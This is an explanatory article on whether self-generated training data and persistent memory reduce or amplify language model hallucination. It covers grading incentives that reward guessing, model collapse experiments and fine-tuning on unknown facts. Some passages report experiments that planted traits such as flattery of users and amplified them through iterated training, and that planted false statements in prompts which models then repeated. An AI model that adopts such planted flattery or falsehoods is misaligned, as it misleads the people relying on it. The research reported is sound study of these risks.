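# Whether self-generated training data and persistent memory reduce or amplify language model hallucination

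## What is a hallucination, and how can a model's own output come back to it?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, first until its predictions fit a very large body of text and then until it answers questions and follows instructions. The weights hold everything the model can state without looking it up. Some of its statements are false but read as smoothly as the true ones, and researchers call these hallucinations.

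Much of a model's output goes only to a reader, but some of it comes back to that model or a later one. Developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, and chat assistants and software agents save notes that they read again in later sessions. A mistake that returns this way can cause more mistakes, while a checked answer or a correction can make the model more reliable.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

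OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Their plausibility makes them a problem because readers can easily spot gibberish but may not notice a wrong date in the right format. In the research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

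Those dates contradict real-world facts. A model can also depart from a text it was given, as when a summary contains a figure that the original lacks. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, following an earlier survey by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context. It divides faithfulness hallucinations into intrinsic (the context contradicts the statement) and extrinsic (the context can neither confirm nor refute it). Kalai and colleagues, however, apply "extrinsic" to statements that contradict the training data or external reality, which is close to what others call factuality hallucinations. Because usage varies, it is safer to check whether the researchers behind any given figure compared the answers with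 real-world facts or with a document.

The difference between being faithful to a source and being true matters more once a model's output comes back to it as input. Suppose a user mentions that her brother is allergic to penicillin, and an assistant saves the note "user is allergic to penicillin". A later answer that warns her not to take penicillin because of her allergy would pass a test of faithfulness to the note, even though it is false about her.

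### Right, wrong and unanswered

Two models with the same accuracy can make different numbers of false statements. For example, two hypothetical models are each asked for the birthdays of 100 people, and both have learned 20 of the dates. One guesses the other 80 and, with a 1 in 365 chance each time, most likely gets them all wrong. The other abstains on those 80 by answering "I don't know". Both are then 20% accurate, but the first gives 80 wrong answers and the second gives none. If the guessing model learns ten more dates, its accuracy rises to 30%, above the other model's 20%, but it still makes 70 false statements while the other makes none.

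Real models do something close to this. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* counts "not attempted" separately from right and wrong answers. OpenAI published these results for two of its models, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
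| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it makes almost three times as many false statements. Most of gpt-5-thinking-mini's advantage comes from declining to answer. When it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right, as the last column shows.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses another definition, counting any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. One of its tests provides no supporting text for its 100 questions and labels them all "should abstain", so even a correct answer from the model's weights counts as a hallucination. The best method reduced the hallucination rate to between 0 and 4%, but it also made two of the three models decline 10% of the answerable questions. These percentages aren't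 comparable to the SimpleQA ones because the definitions differ.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to two causes at different stages of development.

The first is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large corpus. Spelling follows rules, and a model that has read enough text stops misspelling. Birthdays follow no rule. To make this exact, the paper compares writing with an easier task, a yes-or-no test of whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements from the corpus and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. The result is a lower bound on the share of the model's output that is wrong:

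err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_IIV is the error rate on the "is it valid" test and |V| is the number of valid statements. A birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their real share of the text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

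The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each statement adds to the model's generation error and to its error on the validity test. An erroneous statement with probability above the cut-off adds at least 1/|E| to the generation error but only half of 1/|E| to the test error. Below the cut-off, a calibrated model must assign about as much total probability as the real text does. The few valid statements there cannot account for all of it because each has such a low probability, so most of it goes to errors. If the corpus never mentions somebody's birthday, the model can only guess on the validity test, err_IIV is near one half, and the bound approaches 100%.

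For facts without any pattern, the bound gives a rule of thumb that a freshly pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, less some small corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once.

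All of this assumes an error-free corpus. Real corpora contain many errors, so real hallucination rates should be higher. The argument also assumes a model trained to match the distribution of text. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, so Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

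Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove the opposite, that every computable model must hallucinate. They list all models and all inputs, then define the true answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's, and so on, so that every model gets at least one answer wrong. They count any output that differs from the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", and in the companion theorem on undecidable problems they allow the model to output only 0 or 1. So no model can answer everything correctly, but this is compatible with a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

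The second cause is how benchmarks are scored, which explains why later training has not taught models to stop hallucinating. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while WildBench gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the pressure to guess is more direct where developers also use a benchmark as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights towards outputs that score well.

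The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 3 points when t = 0.75. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

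The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. When only accuracy counted, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61). When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every score, which supports the claim that grading on accuracy encourages hallucination. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, though still far too little. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

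Stating the scoring rule in the prompt worked less well in a harder test. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) ran 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 500 factual questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Moon then kept the line and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise, but it also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of questions. The small models responded to the wording of the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. This counts against stating the rule as a quick fix for models of this size. It doesn't count against the diagnosis, because reading a scoring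 rule once is different from months of selection under it.

A model can also hallucinate when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and ask whether the description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because its training data links him so strongly to relativity that the association outweighs the "not". On 2,925 questions of this type, eight model configurations had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%, and many of the errors persisted even when the model gave the relevant facts correctly on their own.

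The result is the opposite for obscure facts. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) took 111 wrong answers from three models and asked the underlying questions again in isolation, and the models got 2 right. Rarity therefore seems to explain errors about little-known people and dates well, but not errors about Einstein. When a model is used to check its own text, asking again can recover a fact that it learned but misapplied, but not a birthday that it never learned.

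### Through the weights, or through the prompt

A model's output can come back to it through training, which is one of several possible routes. The model writes answers, explanations or practice problems, and a verifier decides which to keep. The verifier may be a person, a program that runs tests, a search engine, another model or the same model again. Whatever passes goes into a training set, alone or mixed with human writing, and training adjusts the weights of the model or its successor to make such text more probable. The trained model can then produce a claim from that text without being given it in the prompt, and with no record of where the claim came from.

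Ordinary pretraining does not filter out falsehoods at this point. As Sadi and colleagues note, its objective rewards agreement with the corpus and has no term for truth, so a frequent falsehood can outrank a rare fact. If a model invents a birthday and a thousand generated documents repeat it, the once-only rule no longer applies, and the next model may state that date as consistently as it states the capital of France. Repetition would reinforce a correct date in the same way. Repeated training on model-written text can also wipe out rare content, an effect called model collapse.

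The other way a model's output can come back to it doesn't change the weights. The software around the model saves what it writes in one session, either word for word or condensed into a short statement (consolidation). In a later session, the software searches this persistent memory for entries that look relevant and puts them in the prompt before the new question, so the model's earlier text becomes part of its input.

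A false statement in a prompt can override what a language model learned in training. Sadi and colleagues planted false statements, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among true ones and then asked about them. Pythia-2.8B, which reads its prompt through attention, the mechanism in most language models, repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items. Mamba-2.8B, trained on the same data but with a different reading mechanism, did so on 566. Prior knowledge gave the attention models little protection. With longer texts, they still gave the planted answer at least 93.5% of the time on facts that both models in a matched pair had answered correctly without any text. However, these were small models without instruction training, and the prompts opened with worked examples that asked for answers only from the text, so the experiment doesn't show how far a current assistant relies on its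 own notes.

| | Output → training set → weights | Output → stored text → prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Everyone who uses the trained model, and any later model that trains on its output | Whoever uses that store: often one person, sometimes a team or a group of agents |
| How long it lasts | Until further training changes the behaviour or a new model replaces the old one | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry; it acts only when the software retrieves it |
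| What people can inspect | The training set, for those who hold it; nobody can simply read a claim off the weights | The entry itself, in plain words, though not always which entry shaped an answer |

An error in a stored note is a smaller and more visible hazard than an error in training data, as long as it stays in memory. If a developer later trains on saved conversations or agents' notes, one person's false entry can end up in weights that everybody uses.

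### How errors could add up

A little arithmetic helps to think about repeated rounds, whether a round is a generation of training or a session with memory. It is an illustration, not a finding. Let h(t) be the share of false claims in round t, and h0 the share that arises afresh each time. Let r, the carry-over rate, be the number of further false claims in the next round that one false claim causes, on average, when it comes back. Then

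h(t+1) = h0 + r · h(t)

If r is below 1, the share levels off at h = h0/(1−r), where it no longer changes from one round to the next. With h0 = 5% and r = 0.5, the share goes from 5% to 7.5% to 8.75% and eventually approaches 10%. With r = 0.8, it goes from 5% to 9% to 12.2% and approaches 25%, reaching about 22.9% after ten rounds. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would therefore measure less than half of the final share. At r = 1 the share rises by five percentage points every round, and above 1 each increase is larger than the last.

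A verifier that catches half of the false claims before they return halves r. If r starts at 0.8, this lowers the final share from 25% to 8.3%, while halving the fresh errors lowers it only to 12.5%. If r starts below two thirds, halving the fresh errors lowers the share more.

Measuring r is difficult, as an experiment within single answers shows. Sadi and colleagues took answers in which further claims followed a first wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the replacement being true or read as a measure of carry-over from the original mistake.

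The equation leaves out a lot. It has no saturation, although a share cannot pass 100% and growth would have to flatten long before that, since a claim that is already false cannot become false again. It treats all facts alike, although a frequently repeated capital city and a birthday mentioned once surely differ in both h0 and r. It holds the verifier fixed, while a real one may improve or, where the model checks itself, may acquire the model's new errors and start to accept them. It also holds h0 constant, so when r is zero or above, the returning text can only do harm. Any benefit has to come from a lower h0, for instance when a stored note supplies a date missing from the weights, or when training on checked answers teaches a model to abstain.

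## Does training each model on the last one's text make its facts worse?

The simplest way to feed a model's output back into training is to keep all of it without verifying any. Few developers would do this on purpose, but it could happen by accident if they train on web pages that models wrote. Partly for that reason, researchers have tested it many times since 2023. Most were looking for model collapse, in which models lose rare content and later quality, and only a few checked whether the models' output was factually accurate.

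### A narrowing curve and a vanishing birthday

Suppose heights in a population follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A model of this population needs only the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In each round, we draw 100 heights from the current curve and use their mean and variance to define the next one. The average squared distance of the sampled heights from their own mean is slightly smaller than from the mean of the curve they came from. The computed variance is therefore too small on average, with an expected value of 1 − 1/n times the curve's variance for n samples. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds.

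The centre of the curve moves too, because each sample's mean misses the previous mean by a little and nothing pulls it back. If σ² is the original variance, then after t rounds

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

expected squared error of the centre = σ² × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t)

The variance lost in the first line becomes error in the second. In the end, the model assigns all its probability to a single, wrong height. The root-mean-square distance between that height and the true mean is 10 cm, the original standard deviation.

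The typical run loses variance faster than the average suggests, because a few runs whose variance grew by chance raise the average. Half of all runs lose half their variance within roughly 35 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter for language models, since nobody can afford to train many chains of them and average the results. The textbook correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant, but the typical run still loses half its variance in about 69 rounds. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no method of estimating a bell curve's parameters avoids collapse without information from outside the loop.

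Facts can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a corpus consists of N separate statements, k of which give a certain person's birthday, and a model copies the frequencies in it perfectly. When the model writes a new corpus of N statements, each one gives that birthday with probability k/N. The probability that the birthday is missing from the new corpus is (1 − k/N)^N, which is close to e^−k when N is large. A birthday stated once has a 37% chance of being lost, and a birthday stated five times has a chance of under 1%.

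Over several rounds even the second kind is at risk, because a birthday that drops from five mentions to two is in more danger the next time. The same assumption gives these probabilities:

| Mentions in the original corpus | Missing after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

Real models may do worse than this. They don't learn every statement that appears only once in their training data, and developers often generate text at a low "temperature", a setting that favours the most likely words and so makes rare statements even rarer.

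If the new corpus lacks a fact, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, a model trained on it could avoid hallucinating by abstaining when asked. But the corpus still contains thousands of other birthdays, from which the model learns to answer such questions with a day and a month. Unless it has also been taught to abstain, it will probably guess a date.

The invented date then becomes part of the next corpus. If it appears there once, it has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the following round as a true date mentioned once, so copying doesn't favour falsehoods over truths. If it lasts ten rounds, it will have about six mentions on average. But every round can add new inventions, while a lost birthday comes back only through a lucky guess or a source outside the loop.

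### Does the old text go away?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), made the problem widely known. They trained successive generations of OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, each on text from the one before, with the same number of samples every time. They concluded that indiscriminate training on generated text causes "irreversible defects" and that the rarest parts of the original content disappear. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models first lose "performance on minority data" and that in the late stage the model "breaks down fully".

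Shumailov and colleagues traced the decline to three sources of error. A finite sample misses rare events, a model of limited size can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best weights even for a model of that size. The bell curve and birthday examples involve only the first. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article about the preprint, including 10% of the real text significantly curbed the decline in their early experiments.

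Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old web pages remain when new ones appear. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous dataset or was added to all the earlier ones. They trained the next model from scratch on the result. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower loss means better prediction.

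| Model | First model | Fourth model, data accumulate | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama-2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama-2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

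Raising e to the power of the loss gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Over ten rounds of replacement, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 6 to 18, or to about 19,000 at the low temperature. The loss of models trained with accumulation fell slightly, but those models also had more text and more training steps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the replaced dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's text. The extra text slowed the rise in loss but didn't prevent it, whereas keeping the earlier text did. In the control, the loss rose from 1.82 to 2.18 by the fourth model.

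They also worked out why in a simple linear model, where the error has an exact formula. Each round adds some random noise. When new data replace the old, the noise from every round counts in full. When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i²:

error with replacement = c × n

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65c

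Here n is the number of rounds and c is the error of the first model. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation, so accumulation limits the increase but does not prevent it. In an experiment with an image generator, the error kept rising slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces.

Keeping all earlier text in the training set helps preserve a birthday stated only once, although by the tenth round it may be one mention in ten times as much text. However, this also keeps the birthdays that earlier models invented. Loss on children's stories doesn't show which effect is larger, because the stories contain hardly any facts about the world that a model could get wrong.

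A second reply, from Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, is that warnings about collapse often leave out how long it would take. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and is repeatedly refitted to its own samples until only one outcome is left. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of how varied the data were at the start. For corpora of the size that developers use, that number is enormous, so if the toy model is right, "total model collapse poses virtually no present threat".

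This is a good answer to fears of total collapse, but it doesn't cover rare facts. A larger corpus postpones total collapse, yet a fact stated once has a 37% chance of being lost in the first round whether the corpus has a million statements or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues note that one might care more about how quickly the tail disappears. If developers replaced their data with each model's text, obscure birthdays would start disappearing with the first model in the chain, long before anyone noticed the writing getting worse.

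### What happens to facts in larger models

Researchers don't agree on what model collapse is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of quirks from earlier models. None of these meanings is based on how many false statements a model makes. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the experiments as fragmented and their measures as inconsistent in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*.

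Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, came closer to such a count with models of a more realistic size. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models with a public pretraining corpus, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its training on them. It began each text either from nothing or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original corpus, and no other real text was in the mix. These are the results for text begun from nothing:

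| Measure | 7 billion: start | After 3 rounds | 13 billion: start | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.0 | 26.0 | 34.5 | 33.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 59.8 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 |
| Perplexity on the original corpus (lower is better) | 11.04 | 11.84 | 9.61 | 10.24 |

Natural Questions is the benchmark closest to plain recall of facts. The smaller model lost 3 of its 29 points there, a much larger loss than on MMLU, where the right answer is among the options. This would make sense if models lose rarely stated facts first, but the larger model lost 1.5 points on both benchmarks. When the models started from 64 tokens of real text, their Natural Questions scores ended at 27.8 and 32.0.

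Nakamura and colleagues also trained both models for one round on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers use in the next stage of training. Natural Questions scores rose slightly, to 29.3 and 35.1, so extra training itself did not cause the lower scores. But differences of less than a point mean little here, because the paper reports both 28.3 and 29.0 for the smaller model after what appears to be the same single round on generated text.

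A billion tokens is also very little compared with the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. The decline over three rounds is therefore not an estimate of what would happen to a model pretrained entirely on its predecessor's text.

These results also give reason not to use perplexity or diversity as a stand-in for factual accuracy. After one round, the larger model predicted the original corpus better (its perplexity fell from 9.61 to 9.32), but its score on Natural Questions dropped by 0.8 points. The smaller model, starting from 64 real tokens, had a higher perplexity after one round but answered at least as many questions correctly. A likely reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, and only a few of them carry a date or a name. Nakamura and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the diversity of the generated text and the benchmark scores.

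Even Natural Questions measures hallucination only approximately, because the score counts right answers and a lost point could be a wrong answer or no answer. OLMo-2 had only been pretrained, so it had no particular reason to abstain. Most of the lost points were probably wrong answers, though nobody counted them.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to track facts and fluency separately. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a chat model with a billion weights, on 64-token passages for up to about 14 generations. Depending on the run, 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages were synthetic, and the rest came from Wikipedia. They tested each generation on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects, such as world religions and US history. The model had to pick one of four answers and couldn't abstain, so any drop in accuracy meant more wrong answers.

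They describe three stages. The model first keeps its knowledge, then gives well-formed wrong answers, and finally stops following instructions and produces gibberish. The second stage came late in the run with 25% synthetic text, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%, where the third stage followed. One question was about Spain's aims in America, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés. In the 25% run, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6, the model chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by generation 10. In the 100% run, the answer was already nonsense by generation 4.

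The middle stage matches the definition of hallucination better than anything else in the research on collapse, because the wrong answers are plausible and the model gives them high probability.

The experiment had no run with 0% synthetic text, so some of the decline may come from repeatedly training a chat model on fragments of encyclopedia articles. Accuracy fell faster with more synthetic text, however, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Some of the numbers also conflict. An appendix gives a mean accuracy of 0.72 for a condition that the paper's own chart shows below 0.35. The untrained model also answers the question about Spain correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third, although it should be the same model in all three. The order of the stages is therefore more credible than any particular figure.

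Keisha and colleagues also tried passages chosen for their similarity to one of the test subjects, world religions. Accuracy on that subject then fell by 0.00054 per generation, compared with 0.00837 for general Wikipedia text. Over 14 generations, this would be a loss of less than one percentage point instead of about twelve. The real passages presumably kept supplying relevant facts, which again suggests that outside information is what matters. The researchers tested the effect of these passages only on world religions, so the result doesn't show what happened to the model's other knowledge.

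### A fresh copy or the same weights

Experiments also differ in which weights each generation starts from. Some researchers train a fresh copy of the original model each time, so only the text passes from one generation to the next. Others, including Nakamura and colleagues, keep training the previous generation's weights.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared starting each generation from the original weights with carrying the weights over. They trained OPT-125m for 50 generations on model-written continuations of 1,000 extracts from software documentation, with no real text in the training mix. To measure variety, they converted the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts into points in a 384-dimensional space and calculated the volume over which the points spread. The logarithm of this volume fell by 151 when each generation started from the original weights and by 1,537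 when the weights carried over. Averaged across the 384 dimensions, this means the spread in a typical direction shrank by about a third in the first case and by about 98% in the second. A second, more cautious measure hardly changed when the weights carried over, so the size of the contrast depends on the measure. Gu and colleagues didn't test factual accuracy, and a model that gave the same correct answer in fewer ways would also score lower on their measure of variety.

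Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied something closer to the spread of a false belief. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery of the user or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained a chain of models, each on the previous one's output, to see whether the trait grew. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. They counted an increase of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

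When a fresh copy of the model was trained on documents from the previous cycle, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs and otherwise stayed about the same or faded. In similar experiments with chat answers, Roe and colleagues took one run in which the trait had grown and repeated its later cycles ten times with different random numbers, and the trait grew in none of the repeats. In another case, it grew in five of ten. Where a trait did grow, the text usually got worse too. At worst, answers consisted almost entirely of lucky emojis.

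The result changed when Roe and colleagues carried the weights over from one cycle to the next and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits grew reliably, and the answers stayed fairly coherent in many runs. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The researchers therefore see the main danger in chatbots that a developer keeps updating on users' preferences, if users consistently like some trait.

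A trait can show in every answer, while a false claim about Adam Kalai's birthday would come up in hardly any, so the false claim should be much easier to lose from one model to the next. If false claims did behave like the traits in the document experiments, the carry-over rate r would usually be 1 or less. But errors would still keep adding up at r = 1, because a model makes new false claims in every round, whereas Roe and colleagues planted each trait only once, at the start.

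### Model-written text on the web

This loop can happen without anyone planning it, because models write web pages, programs collect them, and developers train the next models on the collection. The unplanned loop differs from the experiments in several ways, not all of them harmful.

Old text stays on the web, and people keep adding to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider their set-up pessimistic because it never adds new human text. But keeping old text protects only the facts people wrote down before model-written text became common. Someone who becomes known in 2026 has no older archive, and the first pages about them may already mix reports with invented claims.

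Web pages also aren't independent samples, although the birthday calculation assumed they were. A date that one model invents once will probably vanish from the next corpus. But if a hundred websites copy it, the formula gives it practically no chance of vanishing, whether or not it is correct.

How much model-written text is too much depends on the kind of harm. In their review of earlier work, Keisha and colleagues report that Dohmatob and colleagues found even 1% synthetic data can cause "strong model collapse". In that work, the term means that a larger training set stops improving the model, which is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that the error stays limited when text accumulates across generations. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* shows that, for the bell curve, mixing real data into every generation fails in the long run if the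 share of real data gradually declines. Accumulation also lowers that share, to a tenth by the tenth round, but it keeps the amount of real data constant and retains the text of all earlier generations, which may be why the error stays limited.

The source of the text matters as well as its amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its mathematical setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from models that learn only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models without such a source to those that train, directly or indirectly, on their output. A developer is therefore better off training on the output of one known, well-grounded model than on pages of unknown origin.

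To act on these findings, developers would have to know which web pages a model wrote, and pages are rarely labelled that way. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect such text in training corpora, notes that earlier studies describe how collapse progresses but give no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus. Even a perfect detector would only separate human from machine text, so filtering with it would remove a model's correct summary of a scientific paper and keep a human author's mistake.

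## Does teaching a model new facts make it invent others?

A finished model has no information about events after its training data ends. Developers can update it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Continual learning means doing this repeatedly while preserving the model's earlier knowledge. Even if every example is true, training on a fact about one person can make the model give a wrong answer about another.

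### Known facts and unknown ones

Several researchers had suspected that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which facts the model had already learned, they put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples. They collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, then used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

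| Group | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula describes the pattern:

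accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned. When half the examples are unknown, learning all of the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points (8.3 × 0.5). Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its best to 38.8%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were absent from the training set, although the coefficient of U was only −3.0 there. Learning new facts about where places are located could therefore make the model worse at naming company founders.

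Overall accuracy is low because the test includes many facts that the model never knew. The loss of old knowledge is clearer in a run that used only unknown facts, where accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the fiftieth pass.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Out of 100 test questions, the model fully trained on the original answers got about 39 right and 61 wrong. The model trained on the replacements got about 34 right and 21 wrong, and declined to answer 44, but it learned none of the new facts.

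Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an explanation for the effect of these labels. A model that can't yet learn the answer to an unfamiliar question can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, which the paper calls a "blind guess". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the model tended to choose the right letter when the topic was familiar, but its answers shifted towards B and C when the topic was unfamiliar.

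Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions and labeled the unfamiliar ones "I don't know," which taught it to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of labels at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore help only if the developer first finds out what the model knows.

### Guessing, running out of room or interference

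The errors have three main explanations. The model may learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. It may have limited room for facts, so that new ones displace old ones. Or it may apply a new fact to similar names, so that after learning that one town is in Greece, it starts placing other towns there too.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested all three. They began by repeating the earlier experiment on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They counted a hallucination whenever a model gave a wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. These are the results for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights:

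| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

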